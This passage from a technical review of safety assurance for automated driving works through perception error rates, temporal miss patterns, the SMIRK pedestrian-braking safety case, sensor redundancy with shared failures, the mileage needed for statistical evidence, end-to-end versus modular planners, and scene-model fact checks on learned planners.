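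Burton does not expect anyone to prove such a contract for all inputs of a realistic system. The builder instead has to infer from evidence that violations are rare enough, using the failure rate in tests as a proxy for the rate on the road.

How well a test set represents real driving depends on its mix of cases. Suppose a detector makes a dangerous error in one of 20,000 encounters by day and one of 2,000 at night. If 5% of the test encounters are at night, the tests will show about one error in 13,800 encounters. If customers do 30% of their driving at night, the rate on the road will be about one in 5,400. An engineer can correct for a difference between day and night, but Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for automated driving. Any measured rate is therefore an approximation, and a lower target rate requires a more exact estimate.

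*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for estimating the probability that a network misclassifies a random input. The method combines how often each kind of input occurs in operation with how robust the network is to small changes in that input. The paper sets the network's target by breaking down a safety target for the whole system. Its case studies used underwater and ground robots, so the method still needs to be tested on road traffic.

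### When missed detections add up

An average error rate also does not show the timing of errors, which can determine whether a car stops in time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) therefore describes errors as patterns over time, and their MoSAFE method (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) identifies which patterns are dangerous.

In their main example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It should brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and stop 5 metres short after 15 seconds. The analysis runs backwards from the crash:

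1. **From crash to braking.** The engineers interrupt the braking in a model of the manoeuvre and let the car speed up again, at up to 1 metre per second squared. It can later brake at up to 8. Interruptions that total less than 1.97 seconds never cause a crash, however the time is divided. Above 3.57 seconds, the impact can be fast enough for the highest severity class, S3.
2. **From braking to tracking.** The modelled planner fails to brake at exactly those moments when the vehicle ahead is missing from its input.
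3. **From tracking to detection.** The tracker keeps a vehicle on the list for a few frames after the last detection. It can bridge some misses and never adds any.

The result is a limit on how many frames the detector can safely miss. At ten frames a second, the approach lasts 150 frames, and missing fewer than 19 of them cannot cause a crash.

Two detectors that each miss 1% of frames can differ enormously on this test. If one detector's misses are independent, its chance of missing 19 or more frames in a single approach is below one in a trillion. The other might miss one vehicle in 100 throughout the approach because the vehicle has an unusual shape, and then one approach in 100 can end in a crash. The builder therefore has to measure errors per approach as well as per frame.

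Another kind of error, underestimating the car's own speed, is harmless here even when it is large. By Czarnecki and Kuwajima's formulas, a car that underestimates its speed by 29% throughout the stop brakes half as hard as it should at each moment. But it keeps recalculating as the gap closes, so it overshoots the stopping point by less than 2 metres, within the 5 metres available.

The two researchers checked their reasoning on WISE-ADS, a complete driving system, in a detailed simulator. After adjusting the model to that system's speeds and delays, they calculated that it could safely miss up to 16 frames, because the car could still brake in time after 7 and the tracker would cover another 9. They then suppressed the detections for a run of frames at the worst moment, 100 times for each length of run. Runs of 23 frames caused no collisions, runs of 24 caused a collision in 17% of cases,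 and runs of 27 always caused one. The calculation was cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it lost track of the vehicle ahead.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the simulated figure and propose limiting how often 24 or more misses occur within 56 frames, the length of this manoeuvre. This weakens the method somewhat, because a hundred runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. A builder who wants the guarantee should stay with 16.

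The backward reasoning stops at the detector, because nobody can write down which images will produce a run of misses. Engineers test the detector instead, sorting recordings by vehicle type, road layout and weather, and estimating how often the dangerous pattern occurs in each group. Czarnecki and Kuwajima do not think the builder has to find the cause of each pattern, a less demanding view than Priyadershi and colleagues took of the standards.

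They also acknowledge that this reasoning does not work for systems built mainly from neural networks, because engineers cannot state a limit on errors in the unreadable arrays that the stages exchange. It can still work for a jointly trained system that keeps versions of conventional algorithms between its networks. This is one of the better arguments for a readable interface between perception and planning, although here too the interface needs to contain only a distance and a speed.

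### A pedestrian-braking system and its results

Few builders publish the requirements for a learned perception component together with the results. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) includes both in a complete safety case that follows AMLAS. SMIRK is an open-source emergency system that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

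SMIRK's radar first has to report an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data, to prevent "ghost braking" for something that is not a person. These are the results on images that the developers had kept apart for verification:

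| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | At most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The two networks together meet all four limits, but the pedestrian detector alone produces too many false detections. The system also had to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, and its largest error was under 13 centimetres.

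However, the safety case contains two versions of the last limit in the table. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but Borg and colleagues judge the results against 3%. The measured 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

One safety measure can also weaken another. The anomaly detector removed most of the false detections but increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Across all distances, more than nine in ten of the additional misses involved the same figure, a male construction worker. The detector presumably filtered him out because he looked too different from the three people in the training data.

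In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. Those collisions belong to the second term of the bound, because they happened even though perception worked correctly.

None of this evidence gives a crash rate. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in AMLAS and then confirmed in simulation that it suited SMIRK, whereas MoSAFE would start from an acceptable crash rate and work back to a requirement for the detector. The evidence is also narrow. All the images came from a simulator with eight human figures, every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and the objects that should not trigger braking were basic shapes such as cones and cubes. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data are particularly prone to this narrowness,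 since a scene contains only what a developer puts there.

### A safety margin chosen on training data

A builder can add a margin to allow for imprecise perception. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, examine a simple margin and try to prove that it works. Their detector draws a box around each pedestrian in an image. Developers usually score a predicted box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. This score can be a poor guide to safety. A box can score above 0.5 while cutting off part of the pedestrian, and the planner might treat the missing part as free road. If the box is much too large, it may score below 0.5 even though a planner that stays out of it will not hit the pedestrian.

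Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. They measure how much each predicted box in the training data would have to grow to cover its labelled box, and take the largest factors, which in their example are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height. The car then enlarges every predicted box by those factors while driving.

Their first argument for this margin had two premises:

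- The training data faithfully represent the operational design domain.
- On the training data, the enlarged box always covers the label.

They translated both into logic and tried to prove that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian on the road. The proof failed because nobody had stated that the labels contain the pedestrians. If a labeler left out a pedestrian's arm, a box could cover the label but not the arm. The theorem prover accepted the argument after they added the missing premise and the rule that a box covering a second box also covers whatever the second box covers.

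The exercise also exposed a problem with methods that calculate overall confidence from the confidence in each premise. With full confidence in the two original premises, such a method could produce full confidence in a conclusion that did not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated confidence is at best an upper limit.

But the proof still depends on its first premise. Formally, the premise is that any relation between the network's output and the image that holds throughout the training data also holds throughout the operational design domain. Cheng and colleagues call this condition extremely strong and use it to keep the example simple. Taken literally, it cannot be true of a real road, because every training image belongs to the training set, and the premise would therefore imply that the car never sees a new image. A weaker premise, limited to how well boxes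 fit, would avoid this problem, but the builder would have to support it with measurements on other data. The margin also doesn't protect a pedestrian whom the detector misses entirely, because there is no box to enlarge.

### Redundant sensors and shared errors

Builders commonly reply that a car has more than one detector. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one relevant object in 1,000, and fail independently, both will miss the same object once in a million encounters. At ten encounters an hour, the rate of dangerous errors falls to one per 100,000 hours.

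Like Werling and colleagues' calculation for three sensors, this one depends on independent failures. Let s be the chance of a condition that defeats both sensors at once, such as dense spray behind a lorry, and let p and q be their chances of a miss in all other conditions. Then

P(both miss) = s + (1 − s)pq

If s is one in 10,000 and p and q are each one in 1,000, both sensors miss an object in about one encounter out of 9,900. The car is back to roughly one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, and perfect performance in all other conditions would barely lower that rate. Weather is only one source of shared errors. Two networks may have learned from the same recordings with the same labelling mistakes, or both may pass their detections to one tracker that drops the object.

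Czarnecki and Kuwajima's breakdown of the crash rate treats dangerous failures of different components as mutually exclusive, which is good enough while each is rare. They add that builders who rely on redundancy must model simultaneous failures explicitly, for example with an error pattern that covers the camera and laser scanner together. Engineers can then search recordings for joint misses, where both sensors miss at once, instead of multiplying the two sensors' rates. Joint misses are rare if the design is good, so finding enough of them takes a great deal of driving.

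A second sensor does not always add redundancy either. In SMIRK, the car brakes only if the radar detects an object and the camera network then recognizes it as a pedestrian. This protects against ghost braking but increases the number of missed pedestrians. If the radar and the camera network each missed one pedestrian in 1,000, the system would miss about one in 500.

### Margins for uncertainty

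Safety rules can also allow for measurement errors. Suppose perception may overstate the gap to Car 2 by up to e and Car 2's speed by up to u. With v for the self-driving car's speed and w for the measured speed of Car 2, the minimum measured gap becomes

g = vt + v²/2b − (w − u)²/2a + e

If e is 1 metre, u is 2 metres per second and the other values are unchanged, Car 2 might stop in 49 metres instead of 56, and the minimum gap rises from 34 metres to 42. The proof then holds for every error within those limits. This moderate increase in the gap removes small errors from the first term of the bound, but the formula does not cover the case where Car 2 is missing from the scene model.

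Fixed limits have to cover the worst conditions in the operational design domain, so the car is always cautious. A more flexible design would let the perception system report its own uncertainty, so that the car keeps 42 metres in haze and 36 in clear air. In 2025, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren set out what a developer would have to show about such a design in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*. Two of the three work at Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software. Their argument starts from Warg and colleagues' budget for accidents. The car estimates how likely each type of accident is in its current situation, including rare ones such as an animal running out, and restricts its driving so that the fleet stays within the budget.

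The scene model must be accurate, and its uncertainties must be statistically reliable. In Burton's example, about 80% of the objects that a network detects with a confidence of 0.8 should be real. If the safety case assumes that 99.9% of perceived distances are correct to within a metre, but the true figure is 99%, errors will exceed that margin ten times as often as assumed.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues say that how to design a perception system that produces reliable estimates, particularly one based on machine learning, is an open research question. They say the same of anomaly detection and the reliability of reported sensor capabilities. The design therefore replaces the requirement that perception errors stay within a fixed limit with another requirement that may be just as hard to demonstrate.

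### Checking the model in service

Gyllenhammar and colleagues also want the builder to keep collecting data after release and use it to confirm or reject the models behind the safety argument. The builder has to check those models again whenever the operational design domain changes. Collecting data after release is the most direct answer to unrepresentative test data, because the fleet encounters the real mix of traffic and weather.

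Checking the scene model against the fleet's own recordings works best for errors that other data from the same car reveal. If perception first reports a pedestrian at 20 metres on an open road, that person was almost certainly there when the car was 40 metres away, and engineers can count the earlier frames as misses. They can also search for encounters in which the camera detected something and the laser scanner did not. Shared errors are much harder to find this way, since a person whom both sensors miss may not appear in the list of objects at all. The builder can fit some cars with extra reference sensors, or have people review a sample of the raw recordings, but either method covers only part of the fleet's driving.

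Monitoring can also trigger a response while the car is driving, such as slowing down when the images no longer resemble the training data. SMIRK's developers found that their anomaly detector could not reliably separate pedestrians from cylinders at close range, so they applied it only to objects at least 10 metres away. They attributed the problem to a shortage of close-range images in the training data, so the monitor had the same kind of weakness as the detector it was supposed to check.

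## The case for end-to-end learning and statistical evidence

If a neural network produces the scene model, and nobody can prove that the model matches the road, a builder may wonder whether the planner needs one. Hawke, E and colleagues (2021), in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, proposed removing most of the hand-designed layers between the sensors and the planned path. All four worked at Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving software. Their case has four premises:

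1. A scene model designed by people leaves out information that the planner needs.
2. Errors build up as one module passes its output to the next.
3. Learned behaviour copes better with varied traffic than written rules do.
4. People can judge safety by how the car drives.

The first three arguments are reasons to expect good driving, but a builder could be right about all three and still have no safety case, because only the fourth concerns how to show that the driving is safe.

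### What a hand-designed scene model leaves out

Hawke and colleagues think perception can already detect almost anything engineers ask for, and that the hard part is knowing what to ask for. Their example is a pedestrian walking a bicycle, which a fixed set of classes may fail to describe, as happened in Tempe. They add that it is extremely difficult to determine whether a scene model contains enough information for every decision. In the motorway scene, Car 1's front wheels may turn slightly before the car moves sideways. A camera might detect this, but the object list has no column for wheel angle.

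Any fixed list of objects will leave something out, but a network that receives the whole image may not use the extra information. Guan and colleagues describe research in which planners scored well on recorded drives by relying heavily on the car's own speed and motion instead of what the cameras showed. An engineer can see that an object list has no column for wheel angle, but would need to run an experiment to find out that a network ignores it.

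Many end-to-end systems now keep structured intermediate stages, so Guan and colleagues suggest asking which of those interfaces must stay stable for safety, debugging and evaluation.

### Errors between modules

Each module in a conventional system has its own measure of success. A detector's score might rise as much for finding a parked car 150 metres away as for finding Car 1, although only Car 1 affects the next decision. Training the whole system together uses planning errors to adjust the detector, so it improves most where its mistakes affect planning most.

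Hawke and colleagues consider forecasting the greatest difficulty. Any error in the detected positions carries over into the forecast, which also depends on a plan that does not exist yet. If the self-driving car slows down, Car 1 will probably move in, but if the self-driving car closes the gap, Car 1 may wait. A module that forecasts Car 1's movement before the planner has chosen a manoeuvre cannot represent this dependence. They therefore want a single model to learn forecasting and planning together.

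End-to-end systems accumulate errors in a different way. Recordings of human drivers mostly show cars near the middle of the lane. When the car drifts half a metre, the network receives a less familiar view and makes a larger error, so the car drifts further. Developers reduce this drift by adding training examples of cars recovering from being off course, but the examples have to resemble the mistakes the network will make.

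Joint training also makes failures harder to trace. A car may run a red light because it failed to detect the light in bad weather, or because it detected the light but assigned it to another lane. Hawke and colleagues list telling such cases apart among the unsolved challenges for learned drivers. The second premise is a good reason to train the modules together but a weaker reason to discard the scene model, since a jointly trained system can still keep one.

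### Varied traffic and the benchmark record

For the third premise, Hawke and colleagues liken hand-written planners to expert systems, which failed on cases their designers had not foreseen. They point to the success of large networks in language and games such as StarCraft. They also say that a learned driver can move to a new city fairly easily if what it has learned generalises. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiment on this. The analogy with games is also imperfect, because a game has an exact score and a program can lose millions of practice matches without hurting anyone.

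Carmakers have since taken up the approach. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that Nissan was developing level 4 vehicles with Wayve's software on NVIDIA hardware. This is a sign of commercial confidence, not evidence about safety.

Public comparisons of planners are less encouraging. In Look's simulations, the best hand-written planner, working from UniAD's detections, hit a stationary car less than half as often as UniAD's own planner. The detections evidently contained enough information to avoid many of those collisions, and simple rules used it better than the trained planner did. But Look tried sixteen hand-written planners, so reporting the best one overstates how well the method works. UniAD also dates from 2023, and avoiding a stationary car does not test negotiation with other drivers, which learned planners are supposed to handle especially well. Guan and colleagues cite another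 benchmark, Fail2Drive, in which strong end-to-end models did much worse when the testers changed the conditions of otherwise matching scenarios.

A planner's rank also depends on the kind of test. An open-loop test compares the planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording, and a closed-loop test lets the planner drive a simulated car. If the recorded driver braked for Car 1 and the planner would have moved safely into the right lane, the open-loop test counts the difference as an error. The open-loop test also never places the car where its own earlier mistakes would have led. According to Guan and colleagues, open-loop scores that include safety measures predict closed-loop results better than distance from the human path does, but the two kinds of test still rank some planners in opposite orders.

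None of these tests settles the third premise. They cover research systems, and companies that run driverless fleets rarely publish enough for others to compare designs.

### The sample-complexity objection

Five years before Wayve's paper, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) of Mobileye argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that an end-to-end system needs far more training examples than one built from meaningful modules. This objection differs from that of Salay and colleagues, who advised against end-to-end systems because such systems have unstable internal units.

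Let ε be the highest acceptable probability of failure per example. A system that fails twice as often produces, on average, one failure in every 1/(2ε) examples. A test with far fewer examples than that will usually contain no failures, and so cannot distinguish the bad system from an acceptable one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to need several orders of magnitude more than 1/(2ε) examples.

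A modular system can sometimes get by with fewer, because a serious failure may require several smaller ones at once. Suppose the car hits another vehicle only if the camera and the radar both miss it. Then

P(both miss) ≤ c · P(camera misses) · P(radar misses)

where c says how much more likely the camera is to miss a vehicle when the radar has missed it too. If the failures are independent, c is 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use 1.1 in their example.

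Suppose neither sensor misses anything in a million test examples. By their formula, we can be 95% confident that each misses fewer than 15 in a million, and the probability that both miss is then at most 2.4 in 10 billion. A million successes by a system tested as a whole would support an upper limit of 3 in a million, which is more than 10,000 times weaker.

The improvement comes almost entirely from the assumed value of c, but a shared cause of failure can make the actual value enormous. If heavy spray makes both sensors fail once in a million examples, joint failures are more than 4,000 times as frequent as the calculated limit. A test of a million examples has a 37% chance of containing no such spray, so the builder might never notice the problem.

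Their argument also assumes that a detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one elsewhere. This is plausible for ordinary traffic, because nearby vehicles are larger in the image and unusual ones are more often at the roadside. It is less plausible for a person pushing a bicycle across a fast road, who is unusual because of where they are.

The bound for the whole car has one more term, the probability of failure when every module works properly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare such failures to a bursting tyre and assume that they are rare enough to ignore. But the double merge that model checking found in Bosch's planner would be such a failure if each module met its own specification, because the planner would cause a collision even if perception located every car correctly. Bounding this term by test driving takes as many examples as testing an end-to-end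 system. A proof about the planner could reduce the term without those examples, which is a better argument for a formal scene model than multiplying the probabilities of sensor failures.

More recent theory supports part of the objection to end-to-end training. It studies programs that reach an answer by applying one learned step T times. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), the number of examples a learner needs does not depend on T if the learner sees the result of every step, and grows at most in proportion to T if it sees only the final answer. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) restates a result that this growth is unavoidable for some tasks.

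End-to-end learning can also take fewer examples than learning the individual steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a task in which the individual step takes many examples to learn, but the final answer is always the same and takes none. Driving has a rough parallel, since a car that must stop for anything in its lane does not need to learn whether the object is a dog or a box. However, none of this work is about driving, and a car's modules do different jobs instead of repeating one step.

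Developers can also train end-to-end systems on labelled objects and lanes, not just final paths, which gives the learner some of the intermediate answers. Guan and colleagues call such extra tasks one of the main reasons that modern systems work. This weakens the objection to training but not the one about validation. Clubic's *NVIDIA lance un système de sécurité pour les véhicules autonomes* reports that Marco Pavone, who directs NVIDIA's research on autonomous vehicles, accepts that end-to-end development rules out the traditional method of designing and verifying a system part by part.

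### Three hundred million miles

Without that method, and with proofs such as the one about steering in fog covering only a small part of driving, the builder has to rely mainly on outcomes. The amount of driving needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently of each other, at a constant rate r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is

P(0) = e^(−rn)

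To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the builder needs n to be large enough that a car with rate r would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. That happens when rn reaches the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

n ≈ 3/r

For a limit of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the rate in ordinary American traffic, the car must drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars covering 100,000 miles a year each would need 30 years. Every fatal crash raises the requirement:

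| Fatal crashes observed | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |

Even a car whose true rate is half the limit will probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without a fatal crash. The builder must therefore plan for much more driving than the minimum or design a car that is many times safer than the limit.

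Crashes that injure someone are much more common than fatal ones, so counting them gives a usable result sooner. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, 3 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. But estimating deaths from injuries assumes that a self-driving car's crashes are about as severe as those of human drivers. That assumption would be wrong for a car that avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

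### The crash record of driverless fleets

Waymo has the most substantial published record. In a 2025 study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the company examined 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel through January 2025. They compared the crash rates with those of human drivers, matched for vehicle type, road type and location. The driverless cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag, or caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower.

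This is strong evidence that the service was safer than human driving on those roads, although Waymo's own employees carried out the analysis. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. Driving 56.7 million miles with no deaths would only show that the death rate is below about 5 per 100 million miles. Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles in 2026, and no deaths over that distance would lower the limit to 1.5.

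The crash record covers the whole service, so it cannot show which part of the design made the cars safe. The low crash rate may come from the learned components, the structured lists of objects, the trajectory checks or the company's choice of where to operate. Advocates of formal scene models and advocates of learning could therefore both cite the record. Separating these effects would require comparing cars that differ only in their planners and drive the same roads at the same times. No public crash study has made that comparison.

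Records from cars with a supervising driver are even harder to interpret. If the driver takes over before most dangerous situations develop, the crash rate measures the driver and the software together, and the software alone might crash far more often.

### When the car or the road changes

The calculation assumes that the car stays the same while it accumulates miles. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and receives new software every six weeks. Each version then covers about 11.5 million miles, which on its own could only show a death rate below 26 per 100 million miles. Combining the miles from all versions gives a more useful figure, but it assumes that no update made the car more dangerous, which is hard to establish by inspecting a jointly trained system. Hawke and colleagues expect safety arguments to draw on a large and constantly changing body of evidence, as they say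 happens in medicine. In their view, how to revalidate a learned driver quickly after a change was an open question.

A good safety record can also fail to carry over to new conditions. Suppose a car has 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in dry cities and 100 times that rate in snow. If it expands to places where 2% of its driving is in snow, its overall rate rises to about 1.5, three times the old one. The builder could not predict this increase from the dry-weather record, however many miles it covered. A scene model would not solve this by itself, but if it included an explicit assumption about braking force, the builder would at least know which part of the safety argument to check again.

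### NVIDIA's Halos SAFE

NVIDIA sells tools for producing statistical evidence with less road driving. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes Halos SAFE as a framework that tests driving scenarios in simulation and assesses the results against safety requirements. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* adds that Halos SAFE also uses road tests and monitoring of cars already in service, and that it is neither a certification nor a guarantee of safety.

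In the company's technical brief *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues explain the reasoning for this kind of evaluation in more detail. They put human driving at one fatality per 1 to 10 million hours, then add a rough factor of ten for uncertainties such as impaired driving, for a target of one per 10 to 100 million hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, showing that a system meets even the easier target would take about 900 million miles of driving without a fatality. They conclude that no fleet could do this before a product goes on sale.

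They respond by dividing the safety case into narrower requirements and collecting evidence for each. In one example, a car with a supervising driver may have at most one serious conflict per 20,000 hours when crossing junctions without a protected signal. By the same rule of three, showing this takes 60,000 hours without such a conflict. The builder can discard the recordings that contain no relevant junctions and simulate only the rest. Other requirements cover needless emergency braking and camera errors during lane changes.

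These targets are achievable, but they are far from the fatality target. If there is one conflict per 20,000 hours, at most one conflict in 500 can be fatal to meet a target of one death per 10 million hours. The builder needs evidence for that ratio too, and for every other kind of conflict that could kill someone.

As with tests of perception, the recordings must match the driving that customers will do. Topan and colleagues also warn that an acceptable total amount of harm can hide its concentration in one group. They cite an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman in which most of the victims are pedestrians in high-visibility vests. The construction worker whom SMIRK repeatedly failed to detect is a similar case.

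The simulator then becomes part of the safety case. Testing for needless braking only requires replaying recorded sensor data and checking whether the car brakes. Testing for collisions at a junction requires a simulation in which the car can leave the recorded path, other road users react to it, and software generates the images its cameras would have seen. Topan and colleagues recommend re-running real drives in the simulator with the same car and software, and treating any difference in the result as a measure of the simulator's error.

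Comparing simulated drives with recorded ones is a sensible check, but it works best when the simulated drive stays close to the recording. In a simulated crash, the car is usually somewhere it never went in reality, so there is no real drive to compare with. If the simulator makes other drivers brake more readily than real drivers do, a billion simulated miles will repeat that mistake and make the estimate look more precise than it is. Controlled tests on a track can check only a small number of these cases.

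Topan and colleagues also keep some analytical methods. Some of their evaluation software uses reachable sets to decide which road users matter to the car's safety. The evaluation of an end-to-end planner can therefore depend on a formal description of the scene, even though the planner does not.

### Hazard analysis for end-to-end systems

Test results help only with hazards that somebody thought to measure. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method of searching for hazards, to end-to-end systems. STPA treats a system as a control loop. Analysts list the control actions that could be unsafe, such as braking too late, and then look for causes, including interactions in which no component has failed.

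UniSTPA extends this search in two ways. It covers five stages, from gathering driving scenarios and preparing data to training, verification and use on the road. It also looks inside the end-to-end system at its perception, navigation, and prediction and planning modules. Kou and colleagues applied it to a level 3 motorway system. One of the unsafe actions they identified arises when the prediction and planning module misjudges another vehicle's intention to change lanes, as the self-driving car might do with Car 1. They suggest four causes:

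- The training data contain too few complicated lane changes.
- The model is too simple to recognise the early signs of one.
- Delays between modules make the forecast out of date.
- Training gives too little weight to forecasting lane changes accurately.

Each cause leads to a safety requirement, such as adding complicated lane changes to the data. The analysis also produced a design for monitors that check the car's motion, perception and planned trajectory. These monitors can trigger responses ranging from asking the driver to take control to switching the system off.

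This gives builders a useful list of things to check, and makes it harder to dismiss an end-to-end system as impossible to analyse. But the requirements set no measurable limits. "Adding more lane changes" does not specify how many are enough, or how accurate the forecasts must become. Kou and colleagues leave quantitative safety measures, and the combination of formal verification with statistical guarantees, to future work. The method also depends on modules that people can name, so there would be much less to examine in a network that goes directly from images to steering.

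Guan and colleagues found that formal guarantees remain limited across the field. They want future work to report confidence intervals for failure rates and how often safety monitors miss a failure. Their survey excludes systems without enough published technical detail, so it may understate what companies do privately.

### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

Some end-to-end systems also accept instructions in words, which creates a new kind of hazard. A passenger might tell the car to move left while Car 1 is alongside. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial safety case for SimLingo, a research system that turns camera images and instructions into driving actions and written explanations.

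They start with the kind of hazard analysis used in ISO 26262 and add "safe events", in which the car should follow its instructions. They consider nine driving situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and derive two reusable argument patterns from these, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The first pattern divides its main claim into smaller claims about particular situations, such as junctions, each of which needs its own evidence.

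The top-level claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, applies only to the CARLA simulator and to a car with a camera as its sensor. The two patterns cover only the response to instructions, so a car could satisfy both and still follow Car 2 at 10 metres when nobody has told it anything. Yu and colleagues plan further patterns for ambiguous or malicious instructions, inconsistent perception and uncertainty, so the published case demonstrates the method but is not yet an argument that the car drives safely.

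An instruction also has to be labelled safe or dangerous according to the situation. For example, "Move left" is dangerous while Car 1 is alongside but harmless once the lane is empty. To test the claim, engineers therefore have to define danger in terms of how the cars in a scene are arranged, even if SimLingo never builds a scene model of its own.

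## Combining a learned planner with a checked scene model

A self-driving car can combine a learned planner with an explicit scene model in at least two ways. The model can be part of the learned system, which then has to describe the traffic before it picks a path. This helps engineers make separate safety arguments for perception and planning. Alternatively, a separate checker can use the model to test every path the learned system proposes and switch to a simpler fallback when a path fails. This design is more ambitious because it aims to make the car's safety independent of the learned planner.

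### Planning through a readable map

Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020) built an early version of the first design in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*. Their network takes in laser scans and a detailed road map and produces a set of occupancy grids with cells 40 centimetres wide. For each cell, the grids give the probability that a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian will be there at eleven moments, from now to five seconds ahead. They also cover road users hidden from view.

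The planner generates a wide range of trajectories and chooses the one with the lowest cost. For collisions, the cost adds up the following sum over every moment t and every class c of road user:

w(c) · p(c, t) + u(c) · q(c, t) · v(t)

Here p is the highest probability in any cell that the car would cover at that moment, q is the highest probability when the covered area includes a safety margin around the car, and v is the car's speed. Training on human driving sets the weights w and u. The second term adds a penalty for passing close to someone at speed.

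Suppose the network assigns a 30% probability to a pedestrian standing in the lane. An ordinary detector reports only objects above a confidence threshold, so it might not report this pedestrian to the planner. The occupancy map keeps the 30% probability, which raises the penalty on every trajectory through the cell where the pedestrian may be.

Some earlier networks produced detections and a planned path as separate outputs, so the planner could ignore a car that the same network had detected. In Sadat and colleagues' design, laser data reach the planner only through the occupancy maps. An engineer can delete Car 1 from the maps and see how the costs change.

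However, the maps only influence the planner's choice. Occupied space is one cost among several, with comfort, progress and traffic rules, so the planner can still drive through a cell that is probably occupied if every other trajectory has a higher cost. Sadat and colleagues report a much lower collision rate than existing learned planners, which is statistical evidence. Proving that the car keeps a minimum gap would still require analysing the cost function, although that is far smaller than the network that produces the maps.

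### Whether the decision depends on the readable output

Many newer systems have a looser link between the readable output and the decision. UniAD can display the cars it tracks, but its planner works from internal features. Systems that describe the scene in words can have the same weakness. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA model that produces written reasoning along with its driving decisions. Small changes to the camera image altered the model's actions, in some cases enough to cause a collision, while the reasoning stayed the same.

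Their own study used Drive-JEPA, an end-to-end planner that turns front-camera images into 32 candidate paths and scores them. They froze the planner, so any change in its driving had to come from what they added. A separate vision-language model, which takes in images and writes text, produced a fact sheet for each scene. The sheet listed the colour of the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the positions and speeds of other road users, the free width on each side, and the distance to the first point where the car had to stop.

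The researchers then tried two ways of using these facts. The first was to feed them to a learned component, either a re-ranker that chose among the 32 paths or a retrained version of the planner's own scoring stage. The second was a fact check with five fixed rules. It removed any path that

- went more than half a metre outside the stated free width
- came within half a metre of a stated road user
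- entered an oncoming lane
- crossed the stop line at a red light
- continued more than 3 metres past the stated stopping point.

The planner then chose its favourite among the remaining paths.

Jain and colleagues scored the driving on a simulated benchmark of difficult scenes, using a measure that combines collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort. The frozen planner scored 41.2. As a control, in the frames where the fact check had changed the path, they switched to the planner's next-best path without consulting any facts.

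| Use of the facts | Score | Compared with | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact check | 43.6 | No fact check | +2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) |
| Fact check | 43.6 | Control | +2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Fact check with exact facts from the map and annotations | 45.6 | Its own control | +3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |
| Input to the re-ranker | 35.5 | Re-ranker without facts | −1.1 (−2.9 to 0.6) |
| Input to the retrained scoring stage | 39.4 | Same stage without facts | −1.4 (−3.4 to 0.6) |

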